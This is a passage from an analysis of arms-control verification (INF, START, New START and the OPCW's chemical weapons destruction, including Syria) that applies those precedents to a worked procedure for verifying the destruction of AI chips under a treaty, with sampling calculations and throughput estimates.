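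CargoScan was ready in January 1990, but in late February Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and storage of the image tapes. According to Harahan, a wagon carrying a missile came out of the plant on 1 March, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted the machine. The wagon sat under constant watch in a building in the American compound for eight days.

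On 9 March, Soviet officials said they were moving the wagon out. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested, had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection but no X-ray. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. They agreed to change the procedures within five days, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

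The Soviet worries may have been genuine, since a machine that can measure a stage might also reveal details of a missile the treaty allowed. The inspectors had a second way to check the first missile, which limited the gap in verification. The two sides had signed an agreement on the equipment in December 1989, only ten weeks before the dispute began. Parties to a chip treaty should try out their test benches and X-ray machines together well before the first shipment, and agree on what inspectors may do if a machine breaks down or the host objects to it.

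INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START.

### SS-23 missiles outside the count

American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its 239 declared SS-23s, the last of them in October 1989. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had given SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing the INF Treaty. East Germany and Czechoslovakia had 24 each. Even without Bulgaria's missiles, that was a fifth of the number destroyed.

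The United States insisted that the INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles the Soviet Union had transferred to other countries. The Soviet Union replied that the treaty didn't apply because the missiles belonged to those countries. This was awkward for the United States, which had protected West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs during the negotiations by arguing that a treaty between two countries could not cover a third country's weapons. But the West German missiles were well known, and West Germany had publicly promised to dismantle them, whereas the Soviet Union had kept quiet about its transfers.

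The remaining missiles took more than a decade to disappear:

- Germany announced in November 1992 that it had made East Germany's 24 missiles unusable.
- The Czech Republic destroyed its 16 in July 1996.
- Slovakia, which had inherited the other eight from Czechoslovakia, announced in 1999 that it would destroy them.
- Bulgaria, the last country in Europe with SS-23s, finished in October 2002.

A state could likewise send accelerators to an ally before the count. Negotiators could ask each state to declare past transfers as well as current stocks. A state might still lie, but it could no longer excuse an omission by saying it had not been asked about transfers.

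### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty collapsed over a new missile, long after the old ones had been destroyed. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, and said that Russia had deployed it in 2017. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violating it with target missiles, armed drones and a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers, Russia said, could fire cruise missiles.

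Neither side could send inspectors to settle the argument, because the right to inspect had expired in 2001. A joint commission for disputes met but did not resolve this one. In February 2019 the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing, and Russia suspended its own participation the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The destruction had worked, but Russia did not need to rebuild the SS-20 to regain a missile of similar range. A chip treaty that limited inspections to the years of destruction would have the same weakness.

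### START and the B-52s in the desert

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, and it came into force in December 1994. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. START relied heavily on satellites because many of these weapons were too big to hide.

To eliminate a bomber, workers had to cut off the tail section, separate the wings from the fuselage, and cut the rest of the fuselage in two where the wings had joined it. The fuselage cuts had to be in places that were obviously not assembly joints. The owner then left the five large pieces in the open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them.

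The U.S. Air Force had to destroy 365 B-52s at Davis-Monthan. At first, a crane dropped a steel blade weighing about six tonnes onto each bomber. Crews later switched to power saws, partly because cleaner cuts saved more spare parts for the B-52s still in service. Nobody objected to this salvage on principle, since a bomber cut up this way would never fly again.

The rules for missile silos were similar. The owner had to remove the door, then either dig out the top of the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The hole had to stay open for 90 days. But because a country could hide a mobile missile in any large shed, START required the owner to destroy mobile missiles at a declared site in front of inspectors, much as the INF Treaty did.

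New START, which replaced START in 2011, had simpler rules. When the Air Force eliminated its last B-52G under the new treaty in 2013, workers only sawed off the tail. The treaty also gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier, which inspectors could check against a database during visits.

Converting weapons caused more trouble than destroying them. The United States changed 41 B-52Hs so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and disabled 56 missile launch tubes on submarines. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm these changes were permanent. The United States said it had followed the treaty. Satellite images could not settle the question, because a converted B-52 looks almost the same from above as one that can still carry nuclear weapons.

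### Why satellites cannot check shredded chips

Satellite checks are cheap, and the host doesn't have to let anyone in. They work for bombers because bombers are large, normally sit outdoors and have a distinctive shape. Analysts can count the fleet before the cutting starts and the wrecks afterwards.

Accelerators are far too small for satellites to verify their destruction. The best commercial satellite images show about 30 centimetres per pixel. A B-52, with its 56-metre wingspan, would be nearly 190 pixels wide, while about 25 H100 packages, each roughly 6 centimetres across, would fit in a single pixel. Military satellites have sharper cameras, but even from a perfect photograph of shredded silicon, analysts could not tell how many chips had been destroyed, or whether they were H100s or old gaming cards. The intact chips would also have been indoors, so analysts would have no earlier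 count for comparison.

Satellites could still help monitor the buildings. Infrared images can show whether a large data centre is giving off heat, and ordinary images can show trucks leaving or workers demolishing the cooling equipment. But a cold data centre shows only that the chips are switched off or gone, and they might be running somewhere else.

| | Inspectors on site | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
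| Used for | INF missiles, START mobile missiles | START bombers and silos |
| Object before destruction | Can check type and look inside the container | Can check size and shape from above |
| Timing | Must be there during destruction | Can look at any time in the next 90 days |
| Burden on the host | Visas, escorts, access to the site | Leaving the pieces uncovered |
| Works for shredded chips | Yes | No |

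START's rule about leaving the pieces in place could be more useful for chips than its use of satellites. Workers could punch holes in accelerators, and the owner could keep the punched packages in a sealed store for 90 days before they were smelted. Inspectors could visit on a day of their choice during that time and examine a random sample.

### After New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

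Days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. No successor treaty came of it. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for a time, but Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new agreement that included China. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

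Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not agree on any limits, and the Arms Control Association reported in December that negotiations had not begun. No treaty currently limits American or Russian nuclear forces. Each country can still photograph the other's bombers by satellite, but neither has to leave the pieces of scrapped bombers in the open for the other to observe.

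## How the OPCW verified the destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the arms-control precedent closest in volume to a large cut in AI chips. It covered about 8.67 million munitions and containers, and states destroyed most of them in industrial plants that ran for years. The INF Treaty covered only 2,692 missiles, few enough for inspectors to watch each elimination.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The OPCW, based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, does the daily work under an Executive Council of 41 member states, and all the members meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties.

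Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons. These totalled 72,304 tonnes of chemicals, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student debates by the World Federation of United Nations Associations. Russia and the United States held about 94% of the total.

| Country | Declared stock (approximate tonnes) | Finished destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 2017 |
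| United States | 27,800 | 2023 |
| Libya | 1,400, mostly ingredients | 2017 |
| Syria | 1,300 | 2016 |
| India | 1,000 | 2009 |
| Albania | 16 | 2007 |
| South Korea | Not published | 2008 |
| Iraq | Remnants in two bunkers, no reliable total | 2018 |

### Declaring and freezing the stock

Part IV(A) of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex required a state to declare the coordinates of each storage site, a site diagram showing the bunkers, and an inventory. For shells, the inventory listed the chemical, the calibre, the number of shells and the nominal weight of chemical in each.

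Any state that had sent or received more than a tonne of a chemical weapon in any year since 1946 also had to declare the transfer, name the other country and say where the weapons were now. A rule like this in the INF Treaty would have covered the SS-23s that the Soviet Union gave to its allies.

Once a state had declared a storage site, it could remove weapons only to destroy them. It could still maintain them, but it could not replace the chemical or the body of a munition, since it could otherwise have swapped the contents of its shells and claimed to be repairing them.

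Inspectors then checked the declaration at each store. They counted the munitions, identified the chemicals and sealed the parts they had already counted, so that nobody could move the same shells to the next bunker to be counted again. Later they returned on 48 hours' notice, and the Secretariat chose the stores so that the host couldn't predict a visit. When the inspectors arrived, the host had to give them a list of what each building contained. They could count everything, or check only certain buildings or types of weapon.

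Counting shells doesn't show what is inside them, and opening a shell full of nerve agent in a bunker is dangerous. OPCW inspectors could therefore choose a shell at the storage site and attach a unique, tamper-evident tag. Workers sampled its contents later, when it was practical, often at the destruction plant, where they had to open the shell anyway. A state that had filled some of its shells with water would not know in advance which ones the inspectors would tag.

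### Approving a plant before it opened

States could choose how to destroy their weapons, but could not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. They could destroy them only at designated plants. For each plant, the Secretariat received engineering drawings, operating manuals, environmental permits and a description of the process, including its temperatures, pressures and flow rates.

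The Annex set minimum times for agreeing on the inspections:

| Time before destruction began | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 270 days | The Secretariat gives the state a draft inspection plan |
| 240 days | Inspectors make their first visit to the plant |
| 180 days | The Executive Council finishes reviewing the plan |
| 60 days | Inspectors get access to install and test their equipment |

A rule like the last one might have prevented the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Disagreements between the Secretariat and the host about an inspection plan went to the Executive Council, and then to the Conference if the Council could not settle them.

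The Secretariat also learned about a plant's design early enough to ask for changes, such as a better place to measure the chemical. Changing a design costs much less than modifying a finished plant that contains nerve agent.

### Inside an operating plant

Inspectors had the right to be at a plant for the whole time that it was destroying weapons. Teams lived nearby and worked in shifts, and for many years this took up most of the OPCW's inspection effort. A batch of rockets would go through roughly these checks:

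1. At least four hours before a truck left the store, the host told the team leader in writing what it carried, including any tagged items.
2. Inspectors counted the rockets on arrival and checked seals and tags. The rockets went into a holding area, which the inspectors also monitored.
3. Machines opened each rocket behind thick walls and drained the chemical into a tank. Cameras let the inspectors count the rockets going in.
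4. Scales or flow meters measured the liquid, and a laboratory analysed samples to confirm which chemical it was.
5. Workers burned the liquid or broke it down with water or alkali, a process called neutralisation. Inspectors followed the temperatures and sample results.
6. Workers heated or cut up the empty metal parts, and inspectors checked that nobody could refill them.
7. At the end of each period, the Secretariat confirmed how much the state had destroyed.

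Some readings came from the plant's own instruments, because the operators needed the same temperatures and weights. The Annex allowed this if the data came with "appropriate data authentication", since a host could otherwise send inspectors false readings. Inspectors also watched the installation of the inspection equipment and tested it themselves.

### Comparing what went in with what came out

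Material accounting means checking that the amount entering a process matches the amount leaving it. An American M55 rocket holds about 4.9 kilograms of sarin, a nerve agent, so draining 1,000 rockets into a tank should yield about 4,900 kilograms. If the tank's scale shows only 4,750 kilograms, the missing 150 kilograms might have been stolen. The shortfall might also arise because some liquid always clings to the inside of a warhead and the declared weight is only nominal.

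Inspectors could weigh a random sample of drained warheads. If each still held 0.15 kilograms on average, the account would balance:

4,750 + (1,000 × 0.15) = 4,900 kg

Chemistry gives a further check. Hot water turns mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, into thiodiglycol and hydrochloric acid:

C₄H₈Cl₂S + 2 H₂O → C₄H₁₀O₂S + 2 HCl

Given the molecular weights, 1,000 kilograms of pure mustard should produce about 768 kilograms of thiodiglycol. A much smaller amount would suggest that less mustard went into the reactor than the host claimed.

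Measurement errors matter more as the stock grows. A 3% gap is 150 kilograms in a batch of 1,000 rockets, but 3% of Russia's stock would be 1,200 tonnes, almost as much as everything Syria declared. Accounting by weight alone therefore can't rule out a large theft. The inspectors also needed to be in the building and to have item counts, which can be exact. If 1,000 rockets go in, 1,000 empty rockets should come out.

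### When neutralised agent counted as destroyed

The Annex defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way to a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons". Neutralisation does not clearly meet this definition. Neutralised mustard agent contains thiodiglycol, which a chemist could use to make mustard again. Iraq made mustard from thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Neutralising nerve agents also leaves compounds that the Convention controls.

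The practical argument for counting the agent as destroyed was that the liquid is mostly water, with salts and impurities, and a state that wanted new mustard would find it easier to start with fresh chemicals. The argument against was that states had promised destruction that was close to irreversible, and that tanks of half-treated liquid could sit for years after a state had received credit for destroying the agent.

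The question of when a chemical agent counted as destroyed became urgent in 2006, when Russia opened a plant at Maradykovsky to destroy nerve agents stored in aerial bombs. Workers opened each bomb, added a chemical that broke down the agent, closed the bomb again and left it for weeks. Later they drained the liquid and burned it. Russia wanted the agent counted as destroyed once the reaction inside the bomb was over, because it was trying to destroy 20% of its stock by April 2007 and waiting for the burning would have delayed it. The United States held that the agent was destroyed only when Russia had treated the liquid too.

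As a compromise, the OPCW counted the neutralised agent towards Russia's total but kept the resulting liquid under inspection until Russia had dealt with it, much as the CFE states had done with half-converted tanks. This carried some risk, because a state has less reason to finish once it has received credit. Russia did finish, but the states might have avoided the dispute by agreeing on an end-point for each destruction method before the plants opened.

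The United States also had to track the waste from destroying its own weapons. At Newport, Indiana, the army neutralised its VX, another nerve agent, and trucked the wastewater to a commercial incinerator in Texas, where OPCW inspectors also checked the treatment.

### Managed access

Inspectors had "unimpeded access" to the stores and destruction plants. The Convention also lets a member ask for a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. Such a site could be a military base or a company laboratory with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the Convention lets the host protect them through managed access, which Britain and Norway practised in their 2010 warhead exercise.

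The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for certain banned chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. If a building has many similar rooms, the host can ask the inspectors to choose some at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases it can admit only one or two inspectors to a room.

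If the host withholds full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the Convention. The host and the inspectors negotiate the alternative on site. For example, the host may be able to keep a machine covered if the inspectors can first confirm that the machine is too small to be a chemical reactor.

The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and can negotiate for up to 108 hours after they arrive before letting them inside the site. During this time, the host must record vehicles leaving, and inspectors can watch the exits. The delay might be long enough to clean a laboratory, but chemicals often leave traces in pipes, walls and soil, while accelerators leave no comparable traces.

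No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accusation could damage relations, and the accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The OPCW's staff can't start a challenge inspection themselves. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan were a serious concern, but the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

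### Deadlines and the order of destruction

The Annex divides chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve and mustard agents, and their munitions. Category 2 covers weapons based on other toxic chemicals. Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment. Each category had its own timetable, so a state could not meet its target for nerve agents by scrapping empty shells.

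Within Category 1, however, the timetable was based on tonnage, regardless of how deadly the chemical was. Russia started with old stocks of mustard and lewisite, a blistering agent containing arsenic, and got as much credit for each tonne as it would have for a tonne of far deadlier VX. The CFE states had done much the same with their oldest tanks.

Every state had to destroy the same percentage of its stocks by each date, which the Annex calls "levelling out", so neither the United States nor Russia would have had to disarm far ahead of the other. When each had destroyed 45%, the difference between their stocks would have shrunk from about 12,200 tonnes to about 6,700.

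The actual dates were very different:

| Share of Category 1 | Deadline in the Convention | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | On time | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | On time | April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Russia was short of money and did not open its first plant, at Gorny, until December 2002. In the United States, people living near the stockpiles feared that incinerators would release poison. Federal law stopped the army from moving the weapons to another state, so it had to build a plant at every site and get local permits for each one. Congress also made the army look for alternatives to burning, and the plants in Colorado and Kentucky switched to neutralisation. The Kentucky plant did not start until 2019.

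The Convention allowed a state to ask for more time, but the final deadline could not be later than 29 April 2012, 15 years after the Convention entered into force. The state had to give reasons and a detailed plan with its request, and had to report every 90 days if it received an extension. In December 2006 the Conference gave the United States and Russia the full five years. India, Libya and South Korea got shorter extensions. Albania, which had no extension, finished about ten weeks late.

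By the April 2012 deadline, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia just over 60%. The Convention had no rule for missed deadlines. Members could have declared the two countries in violation, as Iran wanted the OPCW to do with the United States, or tried to amend the Convention, which might have reopened other parts of it. Instead, the Conference had voted 101 to 1 in December 2011, with Iran against, to let the late states continue destroying their stocks after the deadline. Each had to name a completion date, report regularly on its progress and receive visits from Council members.

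The United States set a deadline of September 2023 for destroying its chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last munition, an M55 rocket containing sarin. The OPCW announced that all the world's declared stockpiles had been destroyed, although workers at Blue Grass still had waste to treat.

The OPCW could tolerate the delay because inspectors were at the storage sites and destruction plants throughout. Other members could see that the weapons were still under guard and that the stockpile was shrinking. The delay would have been much harder to excuse if a late state had also shut out the inspectors.

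### What it cost

In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to finish destroying its chemical weapons by 1994 for about $2 billion. The work ended up costing roughly $40 billion, or about $1.4 million per tonne of chemical agent. Much of the money went on protecting workers and neighbours from the chemicals, which is barely a problem with chips. The OPCW's entire 2012 budget was about €70 million, so inspection cost very little by comparison.

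Under the Convention, the state that owns the weapons pays for their destruction and for the inspections. Russia needed help, and the United States spent about $1 billion on one Russian plant, at Shchuchye, while Germany and others paid for equipment elsewhere. The Government of Canada (2025) told the Conference that a small number of states had paid most of the bills in past destruction campaigns, and said of Syria that "we cannot use that model again."

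### Destroying or converting the factories

A state that kept its factories could make new weapons, so the Convention covered those too. Fourteen countries declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

Owners had to stop producing chemical weapons at once and make the plants inoperable, while inspectors monitored the plants with seals and instruments. To destroy a plant, the owner had to wreck the buildings and equipment specially designed for weapons. Ordinary pumps, tanks and pipes could go to civilian factories.

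Russia in particular wanted to keep some of its plants because it could not afford to replace them. A state that wanted to convert a plant had to explain its plans and get the Conference's approval. It still had to destroy the special equipment, and the converted plant could be no easier to turn into a weapons factory than any other civilian chemical plant. Inspectors kept the right to visit for ten years. The standard for converted plants is sensible but modest, since any country with a chemical industry has plants it could adapt to make weapons.

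### Syria's incomplete declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed at least hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) recounts that Syria agreed to join the Convention under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avert American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

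Syria's civil war made it impossible to build a destruction plant there, so the chemicals had to be destroyed abroad. Because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from transferring chemical weapons, the UN Security Council had to authorise their removal. Ships carried the declared chemicals out of Syria between January and June 2014. Crews on the American ship Cape Ray neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States processed the rest and the Cape Ray's waste.

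Inspectors verified all of this. They also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Yet Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government.

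The inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They took samples at sites Syria said had nothing to do with weapons, and found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients. They interviewed officials and compared their answers with documents. Since 2014 the OPCW has listed 26 problems with the declaration, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. Syria kept changing its account but did not resolve them.

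In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the members took away its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* notes. So the OPCW knew the declaration was false and could punish Syria for it, but could not find the weapons.

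Libya declared chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors began verifying their destruction. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found hundreds of mustard gas shells that he had hidden from the inspectors.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General went to Damascus in February 2025 with a plan to make a new inventory of sites, munitions, chemicals, documents and people, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors started visiting sites in March.

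Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. Samples taken from buried barrels in August 2025 contained one chemical warfare agent, and samples from January 2026 contained a second.

The OPCW suffered a setback in Aleppo when cylinders that might count as chemical weapons were reportedly destroyed without inspectors present. Former officials had told it about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base there, and it had asked the new authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The Syrian authorities said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

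The inspectors visited the scrapyard and saw parts that "may have been part of the gas cylinders", according to the OPCW, but they had no serial numbers to compare and no agreed record of the cylinders' journey. The new government had little reason to hide Assad's weapons and opened an investigation, so carelessness seems more likely than cheating, but the inspectors could not confirm what had happened to the 75 cylinders.

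Regional fighting forced the inspectors out in March 2026, and they returned that spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information, quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

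The inspectors have had much more help than they got under Assad. Former weapons experts have talked to them, and Syria has handed over boxes of archives. By October 2026 it had submitted around 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. As of May, Syria had not completed any of the steps it was given in 2020, but OPCW members had decided in November 2025 that the Council could take progress into account.

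The Syrian government says it has neither the money nor the expertise to finish the destruction alone, and the OPCW agrees. In October 2025 the Council therefore allowed Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy remnants where it finds them instead of at a purpose-built plant. Inspectors must still verify the work, and the method must preserve evidence that prosecutors might need.

In August 2026 an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction it had confirmed in Syria since 2014. They were Category 3 (unfilled) munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had found the bombs in May, and Syria had declared them before destroying them. Syria had also reported another production plant and a newly found ingredient of nerve agents.

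Nineteen of the 26 problems with Syria's declaration were still unresolved in May. In early November, inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

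## A destruction procedure for AI chips, worked through with numbers

The 75 cylinders reported at a military base in Aleppo were gone when OPCW inspectors arrived in January 2026, and the inspectors had no serial numbers to compare with the scrap. A state destroying AI chips could avoid that failure by putting every chip through one fixed procedure. The example here uses 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers. It is only an illustration, since no state is known to have tried such a procedure, and it relies on these assumptions:

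| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Stock | 100,000 working H100s, all on the register |
| Pace of one destruction line | One server every 10 minutes, day and night |
| Test bench | 30 minutes a server, all eight chips at once |
| Quality of the test | Always catches a fake |
| H100 board without its heat sink | 0.5 kg |
| Weighing error | 0.1% |
| Inspectors' posts on each line | Four, staffed day and night |

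A stock of this size is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI had projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 by July 2026, so Horinger would have about 77,000, or roughly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips if the site uses that model.

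### From notice to certificate

1. Notice. Thirty days before the first delivery, the state sends the inspectors a list of the servers, with their serial numbers and the keys of their chips. The inspectors test the chips in their racks and seal the servers before they leave.
2. Arrival. The line takes 144 servers a day. They weigh about 19 tonnes, so one lorry can bring them. Inspectors compare the seals with their photographs.
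3. Reconciliation. Inspectors check the 144 servers and their 1,152 chips against the register and the departure list.
4. Authentication. Inspectors draw about 30 of the 144 servers at random and connect them to a test bench. Each chip has to sign with its key and pass the functional test in the same session.
5. Destruction. Workers open the servers and remove the accelerator boards and heat sinks. Inspectors count the boards into a disintegrator, which cuts them into 2-millimetre fragments. The host and the inspectors each have cameras on the feed and the outlet.
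6. Weighing and checking. Inspectors compare the weight of the boards with the weight of the fragments and sieve the fragments for large pieces.
7. Certificate. The host and the inspectors sign a record of the chip keys, the time, the method and the sieve results. Only then does the register show the chips as destroyed.

The ten minutes in step 5 is the interval between servers. If a worker needs 40 minutes to strip one, four people working in parallel would keep the machine supplied.

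Weighing works much better after workers have stripped the servers. A 0.1% error on the day's 19-tonne delivery is 19 kilograms, while all the processor dies in it weigh only 1.6 kilograms. The bare boards weigh 576 kilograms, so the same 0.1% error is about 0.6 kilograms, a little more than one board. But if the dust extractor carried off 1% of the material, the missing weight would equal about a dozen boards, so inspectors would have to weigh the filters too.

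Weighing an H100 can't show whether it works. A chemical test of the fragments wouldn't help either, because the glass fibre in circuit boards also contains silicon. Chip inspectors therefore have to learn nearly everything before the boards are shredded, whereas OPCW inspectors could learn a good deal from what came out of a reactor.

### How many chips to test

Suppose a state has slipped D fakes into a stock of N chips, and inspectors test n chips at random. Each pick misses the fakes with probability 1 − D/N, so the chance of catching at least one is about:

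1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the part after the first minus sign must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − D/N)

If 1% of the chips are fake, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 100 of 100,000 chips are fake, they need 2,995. These figures assume that inspectors may pick the same chip twice. If they never repeat a chip, the second figure falls to about 2,950. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 × N/D, where N is the number of chips and D is the number of fakes, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

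| Fakes among 100,000 chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 16 | About 17,100 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A 1% standard would be a poor choice for AI chips because 1% of this stock is 1,000 H100s, enough for 62 clusters of 16, the size at which the MIRI draft's controls begin. The standard also allows more fakes as the stock grows. Among a million chips, 299 checks would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one fake only if at least 10,000 were fake.

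It makes more sense to fix the number of fakes that matters. If that number is 100, inspectors have to test about 3% of the stock to detect the cheating, however large the stock is. A state gains nothing by spreading the 100 fakes over several deliveries, provided inspectors test the same share of each.

In practice, inspectors would sample servers rather than individual chips, because connecting a server to the bench powers all eight of its chips. A cheater could then put all 100 fakes in 13 servers. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 13, inspectors would need to test 2,572 of the 12,500 servers, or about 30 a day. That would take one bench about 15 hours a day.

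With three benches, inspectors could test every server without slowing the line. That is probably the better choice for H100s, and they could use sampling only for slower checks, such as cutting a package open and comparing it with a genuine one. Sampling would save even less with Blackwell racks. A hundred fakes fit into two 72-chip racks, so inspectors drawing whole racks would have to test about 78% of the racks.

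### Dead chips and imperfect tests

The formula assumes that checking a fake always exposes it. If the test caught only nine fakes in ten, inspectors would need 3,328 checks instead of 2,995 to catch one of the 100 fakes. That is a small increase, but dead chips are a bigger problem because they can't authenticate themselves.

If 1% of the chips arrive dead for innocent reasons, inspectors who test 2,572 servers would expect to find about 206 dead chips. If the state had also swapped 100 working chips for dead ones, the expected count would be about 226. Such a count normally varies by about 14 either way, so the extra 20 would often look like chance.

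Inspectors would know from the test in the racks that a chip had worked at the data centre a few days earlier, so they could withhold credit until a laboratory had identified the die or they had confirmed that its tag and seals were intact.

If inspectors catch a fake, they should stop the line and test everything still in the hall. They can't retest the chips they have already destroyed, but they can estimate how many fakes they missed. Because they tested about a fifth of the servers, two bad ones in the sample would suggest about ten in the whole stock. If they find no fakes, it means that a cheat with 100 fakes would probably have been caught, which is different from a 95% probability that the state is honest.

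### Choosing the sample after the chips arrive

If a state knew in advance which 30 of the 144 servers inspectors would test, it could put genuine chips in those and fakes in the other 114. The chance of catching it would then be close to zero, regardless of the formula's result. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample only when all 144 servers are in one hall and under watch.

Each side also needs to trust the random numbers. If the inspectors chose alone, the host might suspect them of picking the equipment they most wanted to study. Instead, each side could write down a number and seal it in an envelope. They would open the envelopes together, add the numbers and divide by 144. The remainder identifies a server:

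5,821 + 3,406 = 9,227 = (64 × 144) + 11

So they would test server 11. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random and neither could change its number after seeing the other's. To avoid doing this 30 times a day, they could feed the total into an agreed computer program that generates the rest of the list.

Once the draw is over, the host knows which servers will not be tested. Those servers must stay in view until workers have opened them and fed the boards into the machine. If the host reports that a server drawn for testing has fallen off a trolley, inspectors should count it as having failed the test until they have identified its chips.

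### How long it takes

At ten minutes a server, one line running day and night would take about 87 days:

12,500 × 10 = 125,000 minutes ≈ 2,083 hours ≈ 87 days

Working eight hours a day, five days a week, the same line would need a year.

The world's stock is far larger. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch AI estimate for July that sites with a combined 12 million H100-equivalents account for roughly 27% of deployed AI computing capacity, which implies a total of about 44 million. That total is rough because some of the sites were still under construction.

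An older figure leads to a similar answer. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

The line's workload depends on the number of chips, however, and newer chips are more powerful. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. If the other chips added in 2026 had the same average capacity, the extra 24 million H100-equivalents would be about 10 million chips, bringing the total to about 30 million.

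Epoch AI's sales database doesn't subtract retired chips, so it suits a treaty that counts broken chips as working until inspectors see them destroyed.

| Stock to destroy | 1 line | 10 lines | 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
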